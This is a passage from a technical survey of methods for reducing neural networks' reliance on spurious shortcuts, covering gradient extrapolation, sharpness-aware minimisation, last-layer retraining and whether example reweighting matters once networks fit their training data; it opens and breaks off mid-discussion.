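Their theory shows that suppression helps the worst group when the selected neurons carry the shortcut, but not that the rule will select such neurons. The rule selects the same share of neurons in every network, even one with no shortcut. In a network that relied mainly on the core feature, it would suppress that feature. Pal and colleagues' noise method has the same weakness.

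### Extrapolating between two gradients

Some methods manipulate gradients but turn out to do much the same thing as example weights. GERNE, from Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, draws two batches at each step. Both contain the classes in equal numbers. In the first, the shortcut values within each class are as common as in the training data. The second is closer to balanced. If α_ya is the share of class y with shortcut value a, and there are A possible values, the share in the second batch is

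α_ya + c · (1/A − α_ya), with c between 0 and 1

Let g_b be the gradient on the biased batch and g_lb the gradient on the less biased one. The update uses

g_ext = g_lb + β · (g_lb − g_b)

The difference in brackets is how the gradient changes as the shortcut becomes less reliable, and a positive β moves the gradient further in that direction.

Both gradients are averages over the same groups in different proportions, so on average the combination is the gradient for a third set of proportions:

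share of a in class y = α_ya + c · (β + 1) · (1/A − α_ya)

With known groups, GERNE is on average a form of sample reweighting. At β = −1, it is equivalent to ERM with balanced classes, and at c = 1 and β = 0, it is equivalent to resampling with equal groups. When c(β + 1) exceeds 1, the rare groups count more than the common ones.

However, if the two batches are independent and equally noisy, the variance of g_ext is (1 + β)² + β² times that of one batch's gradient, or five times at β = 1. Asaad and colleagues argue that this extra noise may help training escape sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply.

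The limits on β come from requiring every share to lie between 0 and 1. Asaad and colleagues simplify them to

−1 ≤ β ≤ α_max / (c · (α_max − 1/A)) − 1

where α_max is the largest share of any shortcut value within a class. On Coloured MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples and c = 0.5, the upper limit is 1.22. Training became erratic at 1.2 and diverged beyond the limit. This is to be expected, because some groups then have negative weight and the total loss can fall indefinitely as the network gets worse on them.

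A β within the limits can still produce a bad model. For the two hundred examples with c = 0.5, the limits allow any β from −1 to about 3.22. Predictions follow the core feature only when the conflicting examples have between 20% and 80% of the total weight, which means β is between about −0.33 and 2.33. When β is between about 2.33 and 3.22, the model follows the shortcut in reverse.

If nobody has labelled the shortcut, GERNE first trains an ERM network and splits each class into examples the network classifies with low and high confidence. Suppose 40% of the low-confidence examples conflict with the shortcut, and 1% of the high-confidence ones do. Sampling from the two sets cannot raise the share of conflicting examples in a batch above 40%. Extrapolation can simulate a higher share by subtracting some of the gradient computed on the high-confidence set, which amounts to giving those examples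 negative weight.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The scores for the other methods come from an earlier benchmark whose settings Asaad and colleagues adopted.

| Shortcut labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Training and validation | Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 65.3 |
| Training and validation | Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 |
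| Training and validation | GERNE | 90.2 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| Validation only | GERNE | 90.2 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
| Neither | GERNE | 89.9 | 74.2 | 63.1 |

GERNE did better than plain reweighting and resampling on all three datasets when the labels were available. Without any labels, its CelebA score fell by nearly 18 points. In that case, Asaad and colleagues had to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, which favoured settings that worked for women because most blond people in the validation set are women.

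On Coloured MNIST with known groups, GERNE performed almost identically to resampling, scoring 77.8% against 77.7% with 0.5% conflicting examples. But on a set of face photographs where the label is age and the shortcut is gender, GERNE scored 85.2% and resampling 72.1%. The face-photograph score counts only conflicting images, which GERNE can give extra weight, so some of the gain may have come at the expense of accuracy on other images.

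### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes both example weights and feature gradients, although its designers were not trying to remove shortcuts. They wanted solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Each step first moves the parameters a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient at the original position:

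w̃ = w + ρ · g(w)/‖g(w)‖

w ← w − η · g(w̃)

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, analysed this for a network with one easy feature and one hard feature. Let the score be f = v_e·Φ_e + v_h·Φ_h, where each Φ is the network's output for one feature and each v is its weight in the final layer. With labels of +1 and −1, the gradient descent update from example i is proportional to

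y_i · σ(−y_i·f(x_i)) · (v_e·∇Φ_e + v_h·∇Φ_h)

The logistic function σ turns the score into 1 − p, so the first factor after the label weights the example. The bracketed term sets how fast the network learns each feature. The uphill move raises v_h relative to v_e, which changes both the example's weight and these learning speeds.

Suppose v_e = 3 and v_h = 1, both features point to the right label with size 1, and SAM's uphill move changes v_e to 2 and v_h to 0.9. The network is now less confident, so the example's weight w_i rises from 0.018 to 0.052. The hard feature's gradient becomes about 2.6 times as large, and the easy feature's about 1.9 times. In the notation of the general update, SAM raises w_i and lowers m_j for both features, lowering it more for the easy one.

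Springer and colleagues tested reweighting and gradient modulation separately in an artificial task where a straight line divides the classes on one pair of coordinates and a spiral divides them on the other. Either effect alone improved how well the network learned the spiral. Together they matched a simplified version of SAM that shifts only the final-layer weights in the direction that increases the loss. So the two effects contributed about equally in this task, and neither required shortcut labels.

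On photographs, SAM improved the representation of both the core feature and the usual shortcut, rather than directly reducing shortcut reliance. Springer and colleagues measured how well a new linear classifier, fitted to data in which the features were uncorrelated, could predict each feature from the trained representation. On CelebA, SAM reduced the error for hair colour from 10.9% to 8.7% and for gender from 20.9% to 15.1%. On Waterbirds, it reduced the error for bird type from 11.7% to 7.8% and for background from 21.8% to 19.7%, although the last difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Whether the finished model relies on the shortcut then depends on how the final layer combines the two features.

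## The case that only the last layer needs repair

A network's final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of features from the layers below. If those features already include the core feature, the network may rely on the shortcut only because the final layer gives it too much weight, and refitting that layer should repair the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is usually the case.

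They first tested how well networks trained on Waterbirds recognised the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any conflicting examples reached 38.4% and 94.0%. Training only on grey-background images gave 95.5%, so the other two networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well. The network's output for a whole photograph was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests that it processes the two almost separately and adds them up at the end.

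### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their repair Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. Run a separate set of examples with known groups through the frozen layers and record the features φ(x).
3. Balance this set by keeping every example in its smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
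4. Fit a new final layer v to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. For two classes, this minimises Σ_i ln(1 + e^(−y_i · v·φ(x_i))) + λ · Σ_k |v_k|.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets, and average the ten layers.

"Reweighting" in the name refers to the weights v_k on features, but the method finds those weights by rebalancing examples. It draws on both approaches because it applies subsampling to one layer and blocks all gradients to the layers below.

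On the two hundred examples, the model has only a final layer, so DFR without the penalty is the same as subsampling. If the core feature is still right in four-fifths of each group, DFR reaches the same classifier as reweighting and masking. It is guaranteed to succeed here because the example supplies the core feature, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

The table gives the 2022 results in percent. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

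| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The balanced set for Waterbirds had only about 500 images. For CelebA it would be around 700, since the validation split has just under 20,000 images and blond men are about as rare there as in training. The final layer takes 2,048 features as input, far more than the number of images, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%. Updating more of the network on so little data did not help. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the balanced images gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

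The second stage should also use images the network has not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 80.7%. They attribute this to the network having already fitted those images, so that their features differ from those of unseen images of the same kind. Leaving blond men out of the first stage and using them only to refit the last layer raised the score to 89.0%. The features were therefore good enough to classify blond men even though the frozen layers had never been trained on any.

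### Versions that need fewer group labels

DFR needs group labels for the examples in the second stage. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examine successors that relax this requirement. Class-balanced last-layer retraining balances only the labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps every held-out example and gives it a weight proportional to

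β_y · e^(−γ·p)

where p is the probability the ERM network gives to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a setting to tune. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as one with the same label at p = 0.99. This is the error-based weighting of the reweighting camp, confined to one layer. A third method, SELF, chooses held-out examples on which two versions of the network disagree.

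Earlier work had found that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, and had called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues found instead that refitting generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for training and refitting, while keeping the amount of data fixed. On Waterbirds, the earlier gain had come from refitting on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. They argue that AFR succeeds because its weights balance the groups indirectly.

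Refitting only the last layer reached about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with the same balance. In practice, one can therefore rebalance a small held-out set instead of all the training data.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, change the last layer without using group labels or estimating groups. They first whiten the features, which means rotating and rescaling them until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This matters because of the usual penalty on squared weights, τ·‖w‖². If v_k is the weight on direction k after whitening and λ_k is the variance of the original features in that direction, the penalty on the original features equals

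τ · Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

The penalty for using a direction with a variance of 25 is therefore one twenty-fifth of the penalty for using a direction with a variance of 1. A shortcut that lies in a high-variance direction gains an advantage from this, which whitening removes. Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for an artificial task that resembles Puli and colleagues' and has more noise coordinates than examples. When the shortcut is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time, their formula implies that it contributes only about 2% as much to the score as the core feature does.

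Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also helped on CelebA. These gains support the last-layer position, since nothing below the final layer changed and the method used no information about groups. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, and Holstege and colleagues suggest this is because negation words may not be a high-variance feature there. It would not help on the two hundred examples either, because ERM has no penalty there and only one best solution, so rescaling the features leaves every prediction the same.

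### Where the core feature comes from

Most of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may not have learned the core feature from ordinary training alone. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and subsequent training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after DFR.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
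| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The task only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the features required by the last layer came from pretraining, and ERM on 4,795 images could not replace it. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, ERM without pretraining learned features that were nearly sufficient.

DFR's accuracy also depends on the strength of the correlation. On a five-class version of ColorMNIST, a small network trained without any correlation scored 94.5% in the worst group. DFR came close to that, scoring 93.8% when colour matched the label in 80% of the training images and 91.6% when it matched in 95%. It fell to 80.4% at 99.5% and to 77.3% at 100%. ERM scored zero in the last two cases, so refitting the last layer recovered a lot, but some of the core feature was missing.

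The hardest test used CIFAR-MNIST, which pairs images of digits with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a refitted last layer could classify the photographs almost as well as one trained on photographs alone, but it could not when the match was perfect. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone and then refitted its last layer to classify the photographs, reaching 61.4% accuracy. The network trained on perfectly matched pairs did about the same after refitting, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from the photographs.

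### A linear shortcut in an XOR task

LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis helps explain why the outcome depends on conflicting examples. Each input in their model is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value, x₃, is the shortcut and equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

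The network has p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ_j a_j · max(0, w_j·x)

Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches. To follow the shortcut, neurons only need to respond to x₃, whereas following the core feature requires combining the outputs of several neurons, for instance to compute ½·(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), which equals the label.

Early in training, both components grow exponentially. But x₃ correlates with the label directly, while the gradient towards XOR depends on the small XOR component that a neuron happens to have at the start. The shortcut therefore gets an initial push larger by a factor of about √d, apart from logarithmic terms. Once it dominates, the change in a neuron's shortcut weight at each step is roughly proportional to

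η · w₃ · (1 − λ − σ(m))

where σ is the logistic function and m is the average margin, which is about +m on aligned examples and −m on conflicting ones. As m grows, the shortcut's growth slows, and growth of the XOR component shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), an effect much like gradient starvation.

The theorem applies when conflicting examples are very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/ln d as d increases. In that case, after roughly as many steps as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, with high probability.

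If λ stays fixed, the shortcut's growth stops at m = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 this is ln 19, the coefficient that ERM gave the shortcut in the two hundred examples. The conflicting 5% of the data then supply as much gradient as the other 95%, and both push towards XOR. In a simplified model with one neuron, the XOR component grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 at λ = 0.05, 0.09 at 0.01 and 0.014 at 0.001. Learning XOR would take about three times as long with 1% conflicting examples as with 5%, and about twenty times as long with 0.1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs are consistent with this. When λ was large enough, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

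DFR needs such a split, because a new final layer can then raise the weights on the XOR neurons and lower the others. In the case the theorem covers, the XOR components stay near their starting size, so a new final layer has little to amplify. However, the theorem does not quantify how much a refitted layer could recover. It also describes a limit as d grows, so it cannot be used to determine whether the 5% of conflicting images in Waterbirds counts as rare.

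Just Train Twice and similar methods need the shortcut to be learned *first*, so that an early network's errors pick out conflicting examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis supports this order but shows that the first network can also stop too early. Before the shortcut dominates, the errors may have little to do with it. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for the same order in their own model,

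β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. At α = 0.95, the shortcut must be at least 11% stronger than the core feature.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, make the assumption explicit. Their method sends misclassified examples to separate branches of a tree and then fine-tunes the whole network. If the first model's predictions depart from the shortcut in a share ε of cases, and the shortcut is right in a share ρ of examples, the share of conflicting examples among the errors is

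(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, conflicting examples make up 72% of the error list at ε = 0.02 but only 32% at ε = 0.10. They made up less than half of the list that Just Train Twice produced on Waterbirds, so a real early network can fall well short of the ideal.

The two assumptions are compatible, since a network can learn the shortcut first and the core feature later. But Hill and colleagues note that DFR's assumption that ERM learns both features still lacks substantial theoretical justification.

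### What a linear probe can settle

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's frozen features, and DFR's new final layer is one. If a probe fitted to balanced data predicts the label as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut, intervening in the whole network is unnecessary on that dataset, as long as balanced data is available. If no probe can do this, last-layer repair cannot reach that accuracy either, because every such method produces a linear function of the same features.

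When a probe fails, a whole-network method may also fail. When the digits perfectly predicted cars and trucks, the feature sieve did barely better than the 61.4% from features learned on digits alone. Yunis's repeated projections, however, did make later networks respond to the photographs.

Results often fall between these two outcomes. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to change this by refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised that share to 81.4%.

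The core feature can also be present in a network but hard for the last layer to use. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace this to pooling. A convolutional network's feature maps record where in the image each pattern occurs, and many networks average each map into a single number before the last layer. If a map responds to a digit in one place and a truck in another, the average mixes the two. (A linear layer can sometimes undo such mixing by subtracting one feature from another, so mixed features alone don't prove that the repair will fail.)

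Chew and Wang therefore measured the effect on predictions. They replaced either the digit or the photograph in an image and compared how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change under ERM and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% in a network trained with uninformative digits. They then replaced the plain average with a weighted average whose weights depend on the image, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data. This raised the photograph's share to 95.2% with the convolutional layers still frozen, so those layers already contained the information. Retraining the last convolutional layer instead gave only 85.7%.

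The gains in accuracy were smaller. The new pooling raised accuracy on conflicting images from DFR's 75.6% to 79.0% for the digit-and-photograph dataset, and from 73.3% to 74.6% for Waterbirds, using networks without pretraining. It gave no clear benefit on coloured digits, where the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels.

Changing the earlier layers can still help when a last-layer repair follows. On a four-class animal dataset, Chew and Wang trained the original network with spectral decoupling, the penalty on scores introduced in *Gradient Starvation*. This improved the results of both DFR and their own method.

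## Do example weights still matter once the network fits all its data?

Changing the weights on the two hundred examples changed the classifier because no pair of coefficients could get every example right, so the weights determined which errors added most to the loss. A large network usually avoids this tradeoff because it can fit every training example, including the conflicting ones, which is called interpolation. Training error is then zero in every group, and a loss near zero is still near zero when multiplied by 19. The main theoretical objection to reweighting is that the weights stop affecting what the network learns once it reaches this point.

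### How the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They varied the ratio of the two class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled many more test images as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

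Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks with different random starting parameters. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting parameters agreed 78% of the time. Voting removes some of the randomness, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the weights seem to have mattered little more than the starting parameters did.

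The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only after more than 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so the weights can still matter in a run of normal length, even after the network has fitted its data.

An L2 penalty (weight decay) restored some of the example weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. In a residual network, the example weights kept some effect if the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal activations, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. They were also uneasy about relying on the L2 penalty, because the effect of an example weight would then depend on the penalty's strength, and the theory of importance weighting does not specify how strong it should be.

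These experiments weighted classes and did not involve a shortcut, but they do distinguish the effect of weighting from that of subsampling. When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and compensating weights did not correct this.

### Why the weights drop out

With the cross-entropy loss, an example with a large margin M contributes a loss of about e^(−M). Multiplying that by a weight w gives

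w · e^(−M) = e^(−(M − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5. This is a large change when margins are around 1 and a small one when they are in the hundreds. Margins keep growing because a model that classifies every example correctly can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its parameters.

Two training examples are enough to show the effect. Both have the label +1. The first contains only feature 1 and the second only feature 2, each with a value of 1, so their margins are simply the two coefficients, θ₁ and θ₂. Give the first example a weight of w and use the loss e^(−M). Starting from zero, gradient descent in very small steps gives

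θ₁ = ln(1 + w·t) and θ₂ = ln(1 + t)

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w = 256, θ₁ is 8 times θ₂ at t = 1, 1.4 times at a million and 1.2 times at a trillion. The difference between them settles at 5.5, but the classifier's decisions depend on the ratio, which tends to 1.

A ratio of 1 gives the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest possible value for its smallest margin among all parameter vectors of the same length. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model converges to this classifier's direction under any positive, bounded weights, provided that some linear model can classify every training example correctly. Apart from a constant factor, the distance from that direction after t steps is at most

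(ln n + D + B) / (γ · ln t)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the maximum margin and B is a bound on the weights. D measures how far the weights are from a distribution concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly the model approaches the limit but not the limit itself. Extra weight on the examples nearest the boundary speeds up training. The approach is slow in any case, since halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. This fits the slow fading that Byrd and Lipton observed.

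If no linear model can fit all the data, as with the two hundred examples, the weights do affect the final solution. Xu and colleagues proved that the weights determine the part of the solution that depends on the examples the model cannot separate.

### Larger models can do worse on the worst group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested example weights on data with shortcuts, weighting each group inversely to its size and varying the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network did not fit all its training data, and its worst-group test accuracy was 74.4%. As they widened the network, training error fell to zero and average test accuracy rose, but worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network.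 Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most 57.6% once the classifier fitted all its data.

The large models correctly classified every blond man in the CelebA training set but misclassified most of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorisation, meaning that the model fits an example through details that do not help with any other. They argue that gradient descent favours solutions with small parameters, and that each memorised example makes the parameters larger. A model therefore tends to rely on the feature that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

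To fit all two hundred examples, a model would have to memorise 10 of them if it relied on the shortcut and 40 if it relied on the core feature. Changing the weights does not change those counts, but subsampling to five examples per group does, because the shortcut is then wrong on 10 of the 20 remaining examples and the core feature on only 4.

Sagawa and colleagues made this argument precise for a linear model with one shortcut coordinate, one core coordinate and many noise coordinates that it can use to memorise examples. When the core feature is noisy and the shortcut is not, the squared length of the parameter vector grows with the number of conflicting examples if the model uses only the shortcut, but with the total number of examples if it uses only the core feature. They proved that, with enough noise coordinates, the model's worst-group error is at least two-thirds, whether or not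 the examples are weighted. In a matching case without noise coordinates, reweighting keeps that error below a quarter.

The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 (about 0.05%) conflicts with the shortcut, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. The evidence for ordinary datasets therefore comes from the experiments. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when conflicting examples were rare enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

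### The span proof

The maximum-margin results of Xu and colleagues assume that the weights stay fixed during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allowed them to change at every step, which brings in methods such as Group DRO. Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model f(x) = θ·x with the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². It assumes that the n training inputs are linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. The model then has at least as many parameters as there are examples. If q_i is the current weight on example i, the gradient descent update is

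θ ← θ − η · Σ_i q_i · (θ·x_i − y_i) · x_i

The proof has three steps.

1. Everything that multiplies x_i in this update is a number. Each update is therefore a combination of the training inputs, and changing the weights changes only how much of each input it contains. However long training continues, the parameters equal their starting value θ₀ plus some combination Σ_i c_i·x_i. The set of all such combinations is called the span of the inputs.

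2. Only one set of coefficients c_i fits all the data. Fitting example k requires (θ₀ + Σ_i c_i·x_i)·x_k = y_k. There is one such equation for each example and one unknown for each example, and because the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have exactly one solution. Call the resulting parameters θ*.

3. If training error falls to zero, the parameters must converge to θ*. The difference θ − θ* lies in the span, and its dot product with every training input tends to zero. A nonzero vector in the span cannot be perpendicular to all the inputs, so the difference itself must tend to zero.

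The weights do not appear in the equations for θ*, so ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all end at the same parameters if they start from the same point and drive training error to zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that training error reaches zero when the learning rate is small and each weight settles at a positive value. They checked the result on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and all three methods converged to the same parameters.

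With cross-entropy, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit instead of converging to θ*. Zhai and colleagues extended the maximum-margin result for this case to weights that change during training but converge to positive values.

The conflicting examples still matter, because θ* depends on which examples are in the training set, and the theorem holds that set fixed. Giving an example a weight of exactly zero removes it from the set, so the convergence result does not cover that case.

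### From linear models to wide networks

Zhai and colleagues extended the squared-loss result to very wide networks, whose output stays nearly linear in the parameters because each parameter moves so little during training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The span argument then applies with the gradient ∇f(x_i; θ₀) in place of the input x_i. At any test input of length 1 or less, the final outputs of the weighted network and the ERM network differ by at most a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times as wide would halve that bound.

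The extension requires all of the following:

- The network is fully connected and has a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU.
- The weights of its last layer start at zero.
- The gradients for the training examples are linearly independent at the start.
- Each example's weight settles at a positive value.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely.

The proof doesn't carry over to unregularised cross-entropy. There the parameters grow without limit, so the network moves away from its linear approximation.

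### Does the limit describe networks that learn features?

Because the last layer starts at zero and gradients reach the earlier layers through it, the gradients for those earlier layers are also zero at the start. The linear approximation therefore trains only the last layer and leaves the features at their random initialization. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results from this regime, known as lazy training, may not transfer to ordinary networks.

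*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that "lazy" is partly a misnomer, because many tiny parameter changes can add up to features that evolve during training. But the lazy limit still misses something that ordinary networks learn. In an experiment the paper discusses, a network in this regime scored close to zero on word analogies, while a network scaled so that its features could develop did significantly better.

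In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed a model that multiplies two trainable matrices, one of classifier weights and one with a separate list of features for each training example. The model reaches the same outputs with or without example weights, but the weights change the order in which it learns. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ERM takes about √R times as long to distinguish two rare classes as two common ones. Example weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove this delay.

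A small convolutional network behaved similarly when trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, it learned to separate the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. However, the theoretical model gives every training example its own free features, so it cannot predict how a network would treat a new image. The model reaches the same endpoint with or without weights, but this means only that both versions fit the training labels in the same way. The study also examines rare classes rather than shortcuts.

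The maximum-margin theory is less conclusive for networks trained with cross-entropy than for linear models. Xu and colleagues proved that the best solution under a vanishingly small penalty has the maximum margin whatever the weights, but gradient descent may not find that solution. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which training reaches a KKT point of a margin problem, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. A nonlinear network can have several such points, so different weights could in principle lead training to different ones.

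The learning rate may also matter. The theorems assume small learning rates, while *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large ones make networks rely less on shortcuts. If so, the path training takes can affect which features a network uses, even when the data and example weights stay the same.

No theorem here shows that weights become irrelevant in an ordinary network that learns features. The better evidence comes from experiments by Byrd and Lipton, who trained convolutional networks and BERT, and by Sagawa and colleagues, who trained networks on CelebA. These networks did learn features, and in both studies weighting lost most of its value once the networks fitted their data. The exception for batch normalisation is a reason not to treat this as a general rule.

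### Stopping early or regularising strongly

The simplest reply to the objection is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. In the two-example problem, stopping at t = 1 would preserve a ratio of 8 between the coefficients. But choosing when to stop usually means measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Zhai and colleagues also cite benchmarks of real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

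A strong L2 penalty works by preventing the network from fitting its data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues proved that a weak penalty is not enough for very wide networks. If training loss still falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. On the six digits, all the methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 10 led them to different parameters and kept training loss above zero. This agrees with the earlier Group DRO experiments, in which strong regularisation preserved worst-group accuracy but reduced training accuracy.

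Refitting only the last layer can avoid the problem, because a single layer often has too few parameters to fit all the held-out data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this case for two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. Let π be the share of the rarer class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. With the squared loss, the weight on the rarer class that gives both classes equal error is

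(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second corrects for the number of parameters. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. As δ approaches 2π (0.4 here), the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the errors. The weights therefore become less effective well before the layer has as many parameters as examples.

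In this setting, weighting also does better than subsampling, which balances the classes but leaves only two examples per feature. If each class's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error on the worse class of about 9.4% without weights, 9.1% with subsampling and 5.5% with a weight of 7.

Some last layers can fit all their data. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to Waterbirds, they had about four times as many features as balanced images, so an unpenalised layer could probably have fitted every image. But DFR relies on subsampling, which works whether or not the layer can fit its data.

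### Removing examples instead of weighting them

When a network can fit all its data, subsampling works better than reweighting. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for a small network trained on all the data with reweighting, and the two had nearly the same average accuracy. With subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

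This may partly explain why subsampling performed about as well as weighted sampling in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, despite its smaller effective sample size. Once the network can reduce the loss on every example to zero, noise in the weighted average loss matters less than which examples it has to fit.

### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the cause is the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, which is why a weight amounts to a fixed shift in the margin. They replaced the exponential tail with a polynomial one:

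ℓ(M) = 1 / (M − β + 1)^α when M is at least β

Below β, the loss can follow any curve that joins this one smoothly and keeps the whole function convex and decreasing. At a large margin M, an example with weight w has a loss of about w/M^α. Doubling every margin divides every example's loss by 2^α, so the examples keep their relative influence as the parameters grow.

In the two-example problem with α = 1, the coefficients eventually grow as

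θ₁ ≈ (3·w·t)^(1/3) and θ₂ ≈ (3·t)^(1/3)

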